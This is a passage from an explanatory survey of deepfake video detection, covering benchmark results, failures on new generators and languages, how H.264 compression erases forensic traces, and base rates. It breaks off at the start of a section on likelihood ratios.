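| Detector | Celeb-DF++ | DF26 |
|---|---|---|
| DFD-FCG | 94.3% | 49.8% |
| PwTF-DVD | 92.3% | 63.1% |
| GenD-PE | 89.9% | 69.7% |
| GenD-CLIP | 85.2% | 54.2% |
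| GenD-DINO | 82.6% | 54.7% |
| DFD-HR | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| FSFM | 79.6% | 52.6% |
| Effort | 78.7% | 44.0% |
| ForAda | 75.6% | 56.6% |

DFD-FCG was the best detector on Celeb-DF++ but the second worst on DF26, where its scores were no better than random. A newsroom that chose a detector by its Celeb-DF++ score would therefore have chosen poorly for the fakes in DF26. PwTF-DVD, the flicker detector from Kim and colleagues, lost 29 points. A version of GenD, the detector described in the first section, had the best result on DF26, 69.7%. The three versions of GenD use different general-purpose image networks, and that choice alone changed the result by about 15 points.

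Within these totals, performance varied widely between generators. PwTF-DVD had an AUC of 92.9% on text-to-video clips from Wan 2.2 and 26.7% on clips from Veo 3.1. Scene type mattered much less, at least for DFD-FCG, which scored between 50.5% and 51.7% on all three types. Both detectors did more than 20 points worse on commercial generators than on open-source ones. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that commercial clips are cleaner, because they differ in other ways too. All of them are text-to-video, and none shows an official statement, a category Shykula and colleagues left out to comply with the generating platform's rules.

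### How a detector ranks fakes as more real than real footage

DFD-FCG's AUC on clips from Grok Imagine was 20.5%. Like Effort, it usually gave these clips lower fake scores than real ones, perhaps because they contain even less of what it had learned to detect.

A simplified detector that measures only seams shows how this might happen. Real footage contains some edges that resemble a seam, such as a collar, a hard shadow or the border of a compression block. Suppose three real clips score 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 on seam strength, and three face swaps score 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. The detector ranks every swap above every real clip. Three fully generated clips with soft lighting and smooth skin might then score 0.05, 0.12 and 0.18. They outrank the real clips in two of nine pairs, an AUC of 22%. The detector still treats a higher score as a sign of forgery, as it did in training, but these fakes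 tend to score lower than the real clips.

DF26 does not show which property of Grok's clips produced the low score, so the explanation remains a guess. Eight of the nine detectors scored below 50% on Grok Imagine; the exception was GenD-PE, at 66.5%. A fact-checker who ran a Grok clip through several of them might find that most gave it a low fake score and take their agreement as confirmation that the clip is real. But all nine were trained on the same fakes and tend to share the same mistakes, so their agreement adds little evidence.

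### What people notice and detectors miss

About 118 volunteers also judged muted DF26 clips, recognising 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real videos. They recognised 74.5% of the fakes on Celeb-DF++ and 69.8% on DeepSpeak 2.0, while their accuracy on real videos hardly changed. Shykula and colleagues describe the 52.6% as close to chance, which is too pessimistic. The volunteers called 24.0% of the real videos fake. If they had been unable to tell fakes from real videos, they would have called about 24% of the fakes fake too, but they caught more than twice that share.

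People and detectors often caught different fakes. The table's second column gives the share of clips that volunteers recognised as fake, and the other columns give AUCs, so only the rankings can be compared across columns.

| Generator | Recognised by people | DFD-FCG | PwTF-DVD | GenD-PE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 76.5% | 20.5% | 34.5% | 66.5% |
| Wan 2.6 | 75.2% | 60.3% | 71.6% | 88.3% |
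| Veo 3.1 | 47.5% | 29.6% | 26.7% | 76.6% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5, text-to-video | 42.7% | 76.5% | 56.7% | 82.7% |
| LTX 2.3, image-to-video | 25.2% | 61.1% | 79.5% | 81.5% |

People spotted Grok Imagine's fakes most easily, but DFD-FCG did worst on them. LTX's image-to-video clips were the hardest for people, though not for the detectors. A careful viewer and a detector therefore complement each other, but neither scored well enough on Veo 3.1 to be relied on alone.

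### The same real videos with new fakes

A detector can score poorly on a new collection because the fakes are unfamiliar or because the real videos come from different cameras or websites than those in training. DF26 changes both the fakes and the real videos at once. *SynthForensics* (Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues, 2026) separated the two causes by making new fakes based on old real videos.

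They took 1,363 real clips, 1,000 from FaceForensics++ and 363 from a similar Google collection called DFD. A model described each clip under eight headings, including background, lighting and camera movement, and human annotators checked every description. Eight open-source text-to-video generators made a synthetic counterpart of each clip from its description, and seven of them also made one from a chosen frame. Annotators inspected every result and had the flawed ones regenerated, which left 20,445 videos. In a separate test, raters flagged 37.5% of these videos as fake, against 84.1% of those from nine other synthetic collections shown beside them. Detectors that score well on the older collections may have been detecting flaws that people can also see.

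In their main test, Leotta and colleagues kept the real clips from the FaceForensics++ test set and replaced only the fakes. Twelve face-based detectors lost 27 points of AUC on average. DFD-FCG lost the least, falling from 99.6% to 86.6%, and FTCN, which relies on changes from frame to frame, lost the most, falling from 99.7% to 44.8%. Since the real clips were the same, new fakes alone are enough to cause the failure.

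Detectors do even worse when the real videos are also unfamiliar. LAA-Net, which looks for blending errors, scored nearly 100% on FaceForensics++ and 69.4% with the new fakes. Its score fell to 59.1% when the real clips came from DFD, and to 47.5% when they were unrelated celebrity videos from Celeb-DF. DFD-FCG had trained on real clips from FaceForensics++, so it may have done so much better here than on DF26 partly because it recognised that kind of footage as real.

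Three detectors designed for fully generated video did no better than the face-based ones, with AUCs of 48.9% for D3, 49.2% for MM-Det, and 59.0% for NSG-VD. Detectors made for synthetic video also depend on which generators their designers considered.

### Fakes that people actually shared

Fakes made for research may differ from those that circulate. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, along with audio recordings and images, that had been flagged as suspicious in 2024 by social media users or by visitors to TrueMedia.org, a free checking service used by journalists. Three open-source detectors had averaged AUCs of 96%, 95% and 87% on the collections in their original papers. On the new videos they scored 63%, 51% and 50%. The paper summarises the fall as 50%, a figure later work often repeats, but these scores give an average relative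 fall of about 41%.

People tend to submit a clip for checking when they cannot decide for themselves, so the collection has more than its share of difficult cases, but it still reflects when someone would use a detector. Chandra and colleagues tested commercial programs without naming them. The best had an AUC of 79% and classified 78% of the videos correctly. The team's labellers disagreed on 6.6% of a sample, which suggests that a good program could reach 90% accuracy.

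The collection is now two years old and matters mainly as the first large warning. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on political videos in *Fit for Purpose?*. In September 2025, they tested academic detectors, detectors from a US government research programme, commercial services and general-purpose chatbots on 173 videos. The videos, most of them from the United States, came from a database of political deepfakes, simpler edits and authentic videos that people had called fake.

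The accuracy figures need careful reading because most of the videos were fake. The published percentages imply 141 fakes and 32 real videos in the full test, although the paper's description of the data gives 146 and 27. A program that answered "fake" every time would have been right 81.5% of the time, and no commercial service did better on the videos. The next table shows how many real and fake videos each tool got right, calculated from its published accuracy and the share of fakes it passed as real.

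| Tool | AUC | Fakes called fake, of 141 | Real videos called real, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 85.3% | 89 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0% | 102 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.7% | 106 | 22 |
| Hive Moderation | 78.0% | 48 | 29 |
| AI or Not | 59.4% | 117 | 13 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B (free) | 27.1% | 141 | 0 |

The commercial detection services Hive Moderation and AI or Not made opposite errors. Hive missed two thirds of the fakes and rarely labeled a real video fake. The paper's text describes Hive's errors the other way around, but that description is incompatible with its own numbers. AI or Not caught most fakes but labeled 19 of the 32 real videos fake. LLaVA, a free chatbot, labeled every video fake, which gave it the highest accuracy in the table.

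The academic detectors have the same weakness in a less obvious form. PG-FDD, the best of them by AUC (73.7%), correctly classified 80.6% of the videos it could process, but it did so by calling nearly all of them fake, including, by the same arithmetic, 25 of 28 real ones. This is partly because of how Lin and colleagues combined frames. They took ten frames from each video and, if any scored above 0.5, averaged only those, so one suspicious frame was enough to label the whole video fake. A detector that wrongly flagged one real frame in ten, with independent errors, would flag 65% of real videos under this rule (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

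The government detectors did worst. Their developers had trained them on images from a narrow range of older generators, and one of the three missed every fake video.

Paid chatbots had higher AUCs than free ones, and the best of them beat every dedicated detector. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to regular updates and some paid systems' ability to search online, but they did not test either explanation. The database also includes memes and obvious edits, so a chatbot may identify some fakes without finding traces in the signal, for example by recognising that a scene is a joke or that a politician could not have been in a certain place.

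### Updating the detector

If old training data is the problem, developers can collect new fakes and train again, and there is plenty of evidence that this works. When Leotta and colleagues continued training nine detectors on their new fakes, seven rose to AUCs between 96% and 99%. In the 2024 collection, the best open-source video detector went from 63% to 82% after training on part of the material, slightly above the best commercial program. New fakes evidently still contain traces that a network can learn.

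The extra training that improves a detector can also make it lose some of its old ability. The table gives AUCs before and after the extra training for five of the nine detectors.

| Detector | New fakes, before | New fakes, after | FaceForensics++, before | FaceForensics++, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTCN | 44.8% | 98.4% | 99.7% | 57.1% |
| AltFreezing | 56.1% | 99.1% | 98.6% | 65.5% |
| Effort | 70.3% | 96.4% | 98.1% | 92.4% |
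| DFD-FCG | 86.6% | 92.8% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| GenD | 82.4% | 80.6% | 99.0% | 98.2% |

FTCN and AltFreezing gained the most from the update but also lost more of their earlier ability than the others. Afterward they could detect fully generated speakers but hardly any face swaps, which are still in use. GenD, which allows only a small part of its network to change, kept its earlier ability but did not improve on the new fakes. The researchers deliberately did nothing to preserve the earlier ability, and mixing old fakes into the new training data would probably reduce the loss.

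In a second experiment, Leotta and colleagues trained the same nine detectors from scratch on fakes from four of the generators and tested them on the other four. Seven detectors reached between 87% and 99% on both groups, and AltFreezing scored 99.2% on the familiar generators and 98.8% on the unfamiliar ones. But most of the detectors scored between 50% and 65% on older face-manipulation collections. Current open-source video generators seem to share traces with one another and few with face swaps, so a detector might catch a whole generation of them without training on examples from each. The study included no commercial generators, and all its fakes came through one production process, which the detectors could have learned to recognise.

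DF26 is a stricter test, and its results are less encouraging. Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on official statements only, using image-to-video fakes from one open-source generator at a time, then tested it on the studio interviews and direct-to-camera clips from every generator. The last column averages the results for all ten sets of clips, including those not shown.

| Training fakes | Grok Imagine 1.0 | Kling 3.0 | Veo 3.1 | LTX 2.3, image-to-video | Average |
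|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ (original) | 66.5% | 71.0% | 76.6% | 86.5% | 76.0% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 96.8% | 69.9% | 95.6% | 67.0% | 82.3% |
| Wan 2.2 | 88.5% | 50.6% | 80.5% | 70.6% | 76.6% |
| LTX 2.3 | 74.7% | 65.5% | 73.0% | 78.5% | 72.3% |

Training on HunyuanVideo helped a great deal, raising the AUC on Grok Imagine from 66.5% to 96.8%. Grok's clips therefore contain strong traces that the detector had not learned from face swaps. Training on Wan barely changed the average and reduced the AUC on Kling to chance level. Training on LTX made the detector worse on average, and even on LTX's own image-to-video clips of scenes it had not trained on.

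Visual quality would not have been a reason to choose HunyuanVideo in advance, because it had the lowest quality rating of the seven generators on the public leaderboard that Shykula and colleagues cite. The training sets were small, with at most 71 real clips each, and the experiment did not combine several generators. A larger and more varied set might remove these reversals. On this evidence, adding recent fakes to the training data does not guarantee better detection of fakes from the generator behind a particular clip.

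Collecting those fakes is difficult too. If forgers use a program that researchers cannot run, developers must wait for enough fakes to appear in public. Legal terms can also be an obstacle. For example, the platform that supplied DF26's commercial clips forbids using them to train a detector. Richings and colleagues found that continuing from an old detector works better when only a few dozen people appear in the new fakes. With about 100 people or more, it is better to start from a general image network, because the old detector's earlier training then hurts performance, especially on a type of fake it was not trained on. With half of the newer data, a combined measure of precision and recall on avatars was 81.2% for the detector that started from the general network and 61.7% for the one first trained on the older version.

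### A detector that keeps changing

*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) describes how the company BitMind tries to shorten the wait by running a permanent online competition. Some participants earn rewards for supplying synthetic media, with a bonus if it fools the current detectors. Others submit detectors, and the company builds its product on the winning entries. The challenge material changes about every four hours, but each released version of the product does not change.

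Miyachi and Uys tested three dated versions of a detector on a single set of videos that included clips from Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Kling 2.6 and Wan 2.6. The AUC was 86.4% for the November 2025 version, 90.4% for January 2026 and 93.6% for April 2026. Only the November version was trained without clips from any of these generator families. The later versions were, by design, trained on other clips from them. The rise therefore measures how fast the company catches up once it has examples, and 86.4% is the better estimate of performance on unfamiliar generators. The versions may also differ in design, and the company has not yet tested how much of the rise comes from newer data and how much from better networks.

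A more demanding check used 17,039 synthetic videos that participants made in June and July 2026, more than two months after BitMind froze the April version. That version caught 80.0% of them, with no decline over three weeks, which is a good result for fakes that did not exist during training. The set contained no real videos, so this check did not measure how often the detector flags real videos as fake.

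The 2024 collection does contain real videos, and on it the same April version had an AUC of 82.2%, above the 79% of the best commercial program from 2024. At its normal threshold it caught 224 of 385 fakes and called 59 of 429 real clips fake. With the threshold set so that only 1% of real videos were flagged, it caught 24% of the fakes. A newsroom that must avoid calling a genuine speech fake would have to work near that stricter setting. BitMind, which was testing its own product, published the 24% figure alongside its better results.

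Updating a detector improves its detection of fakes from generators whose output the developers have collected, so a detector from 2026 is a better choice than one from 2019. But the person checking a clip usually cannot tell whether its generator is among them.

### Languages missing from the training data

Detectors also perform worse on languages missing from their training data, because different languages use different sounds and mouth movements. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026) fed 290 Chinese and 290 Spanish voice recordings to eight talking-head generators, using the same portraits as in its English test. It then tested the resulting videos with four detectors trained only on English. On Chinese, three of the detectors lost between 3% and 4.3% of their performance and FTCN lost 18.5%. On Spanish, the losses ranged from 9.7% to 13.3%, and FTCN again lost the most. This may be because FTCN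 depends on movement over time, which speech shapes directly.

Audio detectors can also miss fakes from generators they were trained on when the language is new. *SpeechFake* (2025) trained detectors on English and Chinese and tested them on 46 languages, using only voice-cloning programs that had appeared in training. One standard network did much worse on the unfamiliar languages, and longer training closed only part of the gap. A second network did well overall, probably because it had learned from ordinary speech in many languages before its deepfake training. That approach is encouraging because recordings of real speech are much easier to find than labelled fakes in every language.

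The size of the gap does not depend on language alone. *BabelFake* (2026) compared detectors that use both sound and picture across several European languages and found no consistent order of difficulty. Results on English were closest to those on German, and results on Italian, French and Spanish resembled one another. The pattern changed with the training collection, so a detector's performance in one foreign language is weak evidence of its performance in another. A fake can also combine an unfamiliar language with an unfamiliar generator. *MAVOS-DD* (Croitoru, Hondru and Popescu, 2025) covers eight languages and keeps some languages and some generators out of training. Existing detectors performed worse on those left out.

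Real cases show the same limit. In the 2024 collection, detectors trained on part of the material were on average 7.2% less accurate on non-English audio than on English. Wojciak and anlen report that experts in the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force encountered recordings in Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic, and noted each time that the tools had not been trained on the language. A detector that lists Spanish among its languages may therefore still be unreliable on recordings of a Bolivian politician, even though Spanish is one of the world's most recorded languages.

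## What compression and reposting do to the traces

A detector trained on the right generator and the right language can still fail on a poor copy. By the time a clip reaches a fact-checker, the forger's editing software has usually compressed it once, and each platform that carried it has compressed it again. *Deepfakes in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of 212 works, lists the survival of forensic signals among the assumptions behind current detectors, but this assumption often fails on social media.

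### How H.264 discards detail

H.264 divides each frame into small blocks and predicts each block from neighbouring pixels in the same frame or from a similar patch in another frame. It then subtracts the prediction from the actual block and stores only the difference, called the residual, and the instructions for the prediction. A wall that never changes therefore takes up almost no space. Sensor noise differs in every frame, so no prediction can reproduce it and it ends up in the residual.

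The codec then rewrites the residual as a sum of wave patterns, much as a Fourier transform does, and records the strength of each pattern as a coefficient. Suppose a generator has left a faint ripple, and the residual in a row of four pixels is 2, −2, −2, 2. One of the transform's patterns has the same shape, with values ½, −½, −½, ½. Multiplying the two rows pixel by pixel and adding the results gives 1 + 1 + 1 + 1, so the coefficient is 4. The other three coefficients are 0.

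H.264 then loses information by dividing each coefficient by a step size and rounding the result. With a step size of 5, the ripple's coefficient of 4 becomes 0.8, which rounds to 1. The video player multiplies this by 5 and gets 5, so the ripple survives, slightly stronger than before. With a step size of 10, the coefficient becomes 0.4, which rounds to 0, and the ripple can't be recovered. Real encoders usually round down more readily than this, so they lose more small coefficients.

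The step size doubles with every six-point increase in a setting that runs from 0 to 51. The step is 5 at setting 18, 10 at setting 24 and 64 at setting 40. CRF moves on the same scale, but the setting can differ from the CRF value because the encoder varies it between frames and blocks to keep the quality even. Going from CRF 23 to CRF 40 makes the steps about seven times as large. The table shows what three coefficients become after compression.

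| Original coefficient | Step of 5 | Step of 10 | Step of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (faint ripple) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 23 (soft shadow) | 25 | 20 | 0 |
| 60 (edge of the lips) | 60 | 60 | 64 |

The codec rounds each block separately, so brightness can jump where two blocks meet. H.264 therefore finishes with a filter that smooths across block borders. The filter leaves large jumps alone, since they probably belong to the picture, but it may soften a faint blending seam, which is a small jump. The codec predicts later frames from the smoothed ones, so the loss carries forward. Under strong compression, some block borders are still visible after filtering.

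### Resizing, cropping and repeated uploads

Platforms and users also alter videos in ways besides compression. *Deepfakes in the Foundation-Model Era* lists lower resolution, cropping, overlays, and repeated downloading and uploading, and notes that these steps weaken the generator's traces and add new ones.

Resizing removes the finest detail before the codec starts. If a checkerboard pattern gives four neighbouring pixels the values 100, 104, 100 and 104, halving the width by averaging pairs gives 102 and 102, which erases the pattern. Cropping leaves the remaining pixels unchanged but can remove evidence. A wide shot of a podium, cropped to fit a phone screen, may lose the speaker's arms, which the Zelenskyy model measures, and the background, which revealed the surrender video as fake.

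Changing the frame rate disturbs movement cues in the same way an unstable livestream does. A simple conversion from 30 to 25 frames a second drops every sixth frame, so a lip closure that lasted two frames may last only one. Converting the other way repeats frames, which adds brief moments of perfect stillness.

Some people copy a video by recording the screen that plays it. Screen-recording software resizes the picture, samples it at a new frame rate and compresses it again. Filming the screen with a phone also adds the phone's sensor noise, distorts shapes, alters colours and lowers resolution. *LITE* (Di Chiara, Teglia and Amerini, 2026) describes the last three effects in photographs of a screen.

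Several mild compressions can damage the traces more than one strong one. A coefficient of 13 survives a single compression with a step of 20, because 13/20 = 0.65 rounds to 1. If an earlier upload used a step of 9, the coefficient has become 9 (13/9 = 1.44, which rounds to 1), and the second compression gives 9/20 = 0.45, which rounds to 0. Most laboratory tests compress each video only once, so they probably underestimate the damage to a clip that several accounts have reposted.

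### Which cues survive

Sensor noise is among the first cues that compression removes. Suppose the codec predicts a block perfectly except for random noise with a standard deviation of 2 brightness levels. The transform spreads the noise evenly, so each coefficient also has a standard deviation of 2, and plain rounding keeps only coefficients larger than half the quantization step. About 21% of them survive at a step of 5 and about 1% at a step of 10.

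Spectral traces lie in the same fine detail. Aliyev and Rustamov (2026), in *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result*, trained three older detectors on FaceForensics++ videos at CRF 23 and tested them on more heavily compressed videos at CRF 40. Xception, the general image network, lost 12.8 points of AUC. FreqNet, which learns from high frequencies, lost 21.9 points and ended at 76.8%. But F3-Net, which also analyses frequencies, lost only 13.2 points, and FreqNet was the only one of the three not pretrained on photographs, so its dependence on fine detail may not explain the whole difference.

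The evidence that compression erases the pulse is less direct, but the arithmetic is clear. When a block of 4 × 4 pixels brightens by one level, its coefficient for average brightness rises by 4. H.264 predicts the block from its own compressed copy of an earlier frame, and under plain rounding it corrects the prediction only when the coefficient is off by at least half a quantization step. That takes a change of 1.25 levels at a step of 10, and 8 levels at a step of 64. A heartbeat often changes the skin by less than one level, so the codec keeps repeating the old shade. Some of the pulse can survive light compression, because different blocks reach the limit at different moments and a program averages thousands of pixels. This may be why the Berlin researchers found only an erratic pulse in the older FaceForensics++ videos.

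Traces around a regenerated mouth are fragile because they cover little of the frame, and compression weakens them, as *Deepfakes in the Foundation-Model Era* notes.

Lip movement survives better. An opening mouth changes hundreds of pixels a lot, and the codec has to store that change or the picture would look visibly wrong. Measuring the movement exactly is harder, and the lip detectors LADDER and LIPINC-V2 both lost about 20 points under heavy compression. LADDER's third differences amplify small errors. If blur shifts each of four consecutive positions by up to half a pixel, the third difference can change by as much as 0.5 × (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 4 pixels. A coarser test, such as whether the lips meet on a "p", should hold up longer.

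Mannerisms are probably the most durable cue, because a head tilt or the position of an elbow is visible even in a bad copy and the program measures it over ten seconds. The best evidence is that the Zelenskyy model rejected every segment of the surrender video despite the poor picture. However, one fake is weak evidence, and the result does not show how often the model would reject a genuine speech in an equally poor copy.

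### Fifteen detectors on compressed video

Leotta and colleagues measured how compression affects detection on SynthForensics, whose fakes are fully generated counterparts of real clips. They tested the generators' direct output and H.264 versions at CRF 0, which discards almost nothing, CRF 23, and CRF 40. They compressed the real clips in the same way as the fakes. Converting to CRF 0 changed the average AUC by at most one point, so the H.264 format had little effect on its own.

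The detectors performed much worse under stronger compression. The table gives AUCs for 7 of the 15 detectors, and the average for all 15, on fakes paired with real clips from FaceForensics++.

| Detector | Direct output | CRF 23 | CRF 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFD-FCG | 86.6% | 80.6% | 54.5% |
| GenConViT | 83.6% | 76.4% | 50.6% |
| GenD | 82.3% | 72.3% | 42.4% |
| RECCE | 79.5% | 71.3% | 40.5% |
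| NSG-VD | 59.0% | 57.0% | 64.5% |
| MM-Det | 49.2% | 49.4% | 49.9% |
| D3 | 48.9% | 52.2% | 55.5% |
| Average of all 15 | 68.4% | 62.7% | 45.4% |

Ten of the 12 detectors designed for faces scored below 50%, whereas scores would have settled near 50% if compression had only erased the traces. One possible reason is that the real clips came from YouTube and contained more noise and more damage from earlier compression than the generators' clean output. Strong compression of such footage may leave more blocks and smears, which a detector trained on face swaps could mistake for signs of forgery. Leotta and colleagues did not test this explanation.

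Compression also changed the detectors' ranking. NSG-VD, which checks how brightness changes across space and time, ranked 11th on the direct output and first at CRF 40. Leotta and colleagues conclude that the strongest detectors depend on fine traces that rounding destroys, whereas the weaker ones use coarser cues that survive compression or even result from it. If a newsroom had chosen DFD-FCG for its performance on clean files, its results on a heavily compressed copy would have been close to guessing, and NSG-VD, at 64.5%, would not have been much help either.

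The loss was much smaller on one of the three test sets.

| Source of the real clips | Direct output | CRF 23 | CRF 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ (YouTube) | 68.4% | 62.7% | 45.4% |
| DFD (recorded for research) | 68.9% | 63.7% | 61.1% |
| Celeb-DF (celebrity footage) | 63.0% | 59.8% | 50.5% |

Leotta and colleagues attribute the stability on DFD to its controlled recording conditions. They argue that strong compression makes the noise in these uniform real clips resemble the noise in the fakes, so the remaining cues stand out more clearly than they do among varied YouTube clips. This explanation is plausible. The 12 face detectors lost about 11 points on DFD and about 30 on FaceForensics++, so the difference is not an artifact of averaging.

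However, detectors are not always robust to compression on DFD footage. When Aliyev and Rustamov tested their own networks on DFD's original face swaps, the AUC fell by 13 to 19 points between CRF 23 and CRF 40. On FaceForensics++, the source of their training data, it fell by only 2 to 5 points. A detector's robustness to compression therefore depends on the combination of real footage, fakes and training data, and a single robustness figure is a poor guide to its performance on a clip from elsewhere.

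### When the codec becomes the cue

Leotta and colleagues compressed real and fake videos alike so that a detector could not separate them by compression level. If the real clips in a training set came from a website that uses CRF 28, and the fakes came straight from a generator at CRF 18, a detector could tell them apart perfectly by measuring how much fine detail is left, without learning anything about generation. On a platform that compresses everything equally, it would do no better than chance. It would also tend to classify fakes downloaded from the first website as real.

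*Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (Ma, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that some collections of still images stored one class, real or generated, as lossless PNG files and the other as JPEGs. Detectors trained on these collections reached high accuracy by recognising the file format.

Ma and colleagues faced a similar mismatch when they built AIGVDBench, a collection of more than 440,000 videos covering 31 generators. Their real clips used MPEG-4 Part 2, an older codec, and the generated ones used H.264, so they converted everything to H.264. To find out whether the mismatch would have mattered, they trained four detectors twice, once with the original mix of codecs and once with H.264 throughout, and tested each on real videos in both formats.

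The mismatch made almost no difference to accuracy, which stayed between 99.83% and 100% and differed by at most 0.033 percentage points between the two test formats. The detectors' raw outputs shifted slightly, but hardly any verdicts changed. The single codec in AIGVDBench is therefore a precaution. The experiment is weak evidence that codec shortcuts are harmless, because the detectors were already almost perfect and a shortcut had no room to improve them. A shortcut would do harm on unfamiliar generators or websites, where the real traces are harder to find.

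Real and generated clips can share a codec and still differ in other ways. The real clips in AIGVDBench have gone through two codecs, and some marks of the first can remain after the second. They are also in full high definition, with 1,080 lines, while some generators produced only 320. Before analysis, a program shrinks every frame to 256 × 256 pixels, which reduces the real frames by a factor of about four and the smallest generated ones hardly at all. Shrinking averages away noise, so a detector could learn to recognise how much a frame was shrunk. DF26 avoids this problem by converting every clip to the same resolution, although its real clips have already been through a camera and a website.

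### Training on compressed video

Developers commonly handle compression in two ways. They train the network on both lightly and heavily compressed videos, or they add a part that analyses frequencies and train the network to be less sensitive to the compression level. Aliyev and Rustamov tested both, and only the first clearly helped.

Aliyev and Rustamov's detector, CAFRL, starts with EfficientNet-B0, a small general-purpose image network. It adds one branch that analyses 8 × 8 blocks with a transform like the codec's, and another that uses the phase of the Fourier transform, meaning the positions of the waves instead of their strengths. Another part estimates the compression level and adjusts the weight of each frequency band accordingly. During training, a penalty pushes the frequency features to be the same at every compression level. Aliyev and Rustamov compared CAFRL with EfficientNet-B0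 alone, training both on FaceForensics++ at six levels, from uncompressed to CRF 40. They fixed the rule for judging the result before they trained the plain network.

At CRF 40, CAFRL did worse than the plain network, with an AUC of 92.2% compared with 95.9%, despite having three times as many parameters. Aliyev and Rustamov then checked their own experiment and found eight faults, four of which had put the frequency branches at a disadvantage. One of the eight was that the image part of CAFRL had been trained at a learning rate 20 times lower than the plain network's.

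The test was repeated without the penalty and with the same training settings for both networks. Over three training runs each, the frequency version averaged 95.63% at CRF 40 and the plain network 95.65%. A second design, which gave the frequency branches a stronger role, averaged 96.2%, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more, so a small benefit remains possible. Restoring the penalty added 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

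The training settings affected performance far more than the design did. When Aliyev and Rustamov restored only the low learning rate, performance at CRF 40 fell by 4.1 points in one run and by an average of 3.1 points in two more. Without this test, they would have wrongly blamed the frequency branches for the loss.

Despite the negative result, some useful frequency traces may have survived compression. Used alone, the frequency part of the second design had an AUC of 85.3% at CRF 40, but adding its output to the plain network's changed the result by only 0.01 points. The plain network may already have learned the same information from the pixels, or the two methods of combining the parts may have failed to use it. The frequency part could also be using something other than frequency, since Aliyev and Rustamov did not train a pixel network of the same size for comparison. They analyzed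 only decoded, realigned face images, so the study does not cover methods that read the codec's coefficients from the file.

Training the plain network on all six compression levels instead of CRF 23 alone raised its AUC at CRF 40 by 9.75 points. About 88% of that gain remained when CRF 40 was left out of the training data. Many developers imitate video compression with JPEG because it is quicker, but networks trained on JPEG versions of the same frames, with the same average error, scored 7.5 points lower at CRF 40 than networks trained on real H.264. JPEG compresses each frame separately, so it does not reproduce the effects of predicting one frame from another.

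Other studies report gains from the methods that failed here, but the results need not conflict. Aliyev and Rustamov cite a detector by Luo and colleagues that analyses noise residuals and improved the AUC by up to 0.29 on unfamiliar kinds of fake, but only in tests at CRF 23. PLADA, which uses a penalty similar to CAFRL's, works on JPEG images. Frequency features may well help a detector trained at one compression level but add little to one trained at several. Claims of robustness also depend on how heavily the test videos are compressed. The reconstruction-error detector described earlier lost less than two points by CRF 28, but the quantisation steps at CRF 40 are about four times as large.

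Di Chiara and colleagues report strong results on still images, which also seem to come mainly from the training data. They used 24,000 pictures in three equal groups: originals, pictures shared several times on social media, and pictures photographed from a screen. Their system, LITE, estimates which group a picture belongs to, with 90% accuracy, then passes it to a model trained on that group. The table compares LITE's accuracy with that of CNNSpot, a 2020 detector that the researchers retrained on the same pictures, and with the best result from six general-purpose models that had no such training.

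| System | Originals | Shared on social media | Photographed from a screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LITE | 98.2% | 97.6% | 94.2% |
| CNNSpot, retrained | 95.7% | 95.0% | 95.6% |
| Best untrained model | 70.6% | 65.2% | 58.1% |

The six-year-old detector came within three points of LITE on the first two groups and beat it on the third. Training on examples of each kind of damage evidently matters more than an elaborate design, at least when the test pictures are damaged in the same ways as the training pictures.

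Aliyev and Rustamov's networks did worse on video from other sources, averaging about 96% on FaceForensics++ at CRF 40 but only around 70% on Celeb-DF. On 1,000 videos from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, the plain network trained on six compression levels scored 11.7 points lower than the same network trained on CRF 23 alone. Training on the extra levels had helped it with degraded copies of familiar footage but made it worse on these unfamiliar videos. The fakes in the study all date from 2019 and 2020, and its training videos were compressed with H.264 only once, so the study does not show how a detector trained this way would handle a fully generated speech that several accounts have reposted.

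## What a detector's score proves about one video

AUC and accuracy describe how a detector performs across hundreds or thousands of test videos, but a fact-checker with one disputed speech needs to know the chance that this clip is fake given the detector's result. That chance depends on the detector's error rates and on the base rate, the share of fakes among the clips that reach the fact-checker.

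### One detector, two base rates

Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real videos. The table shows its results for 10,000 clips, first on a platform that scans every upload and then in a newsroom that checks only clips someone has already questioned. The share of fakes in each setting is invented.

| | Platform: 1% fake | Newsroom: 30% fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fake clips | 100 | 3,000 |
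| Real clips | 9,900 | 7,000 |
| Fakes flagged | 90 | 2,700 |
| Real clips flagged | 495 | 350 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 89% |

On a platform where real videos vastly outnumber fakes, most of the videos flagged by a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real videos will be real, because 5% of the real videos is more than 90% of the fakes.

Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, do a similar calculation for a system that guards calls against impersonators. It stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of legitimate conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, only 8.3% of the interruptions are justified, with about eleven false alarms for every attack stopped. If one in 10,000 is an attack, 0.9% are justified. The AUC would be the same in both cases, because it doesn't depend on the proportion of fakes.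 Cutting the wrong interruptions to 0.1% would raise the 8.3% to 47.4%, whereas stopping every attack instead would raise it only to 9.1%. When fakes are rare, reducing false positives improves the reliability of a flag far more than catching the last few fakes.

Nobody knows the base rate exactly, so Ho and colleagues recommend reporting results for a range of plausible values. The base rate can be high among questioned clips. Of the 814 videos BitMind tested from the 2024 collection of suspicious social media videos, 385 (47%) were fake.

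### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures what the detector's result adds, whatever the base rate:

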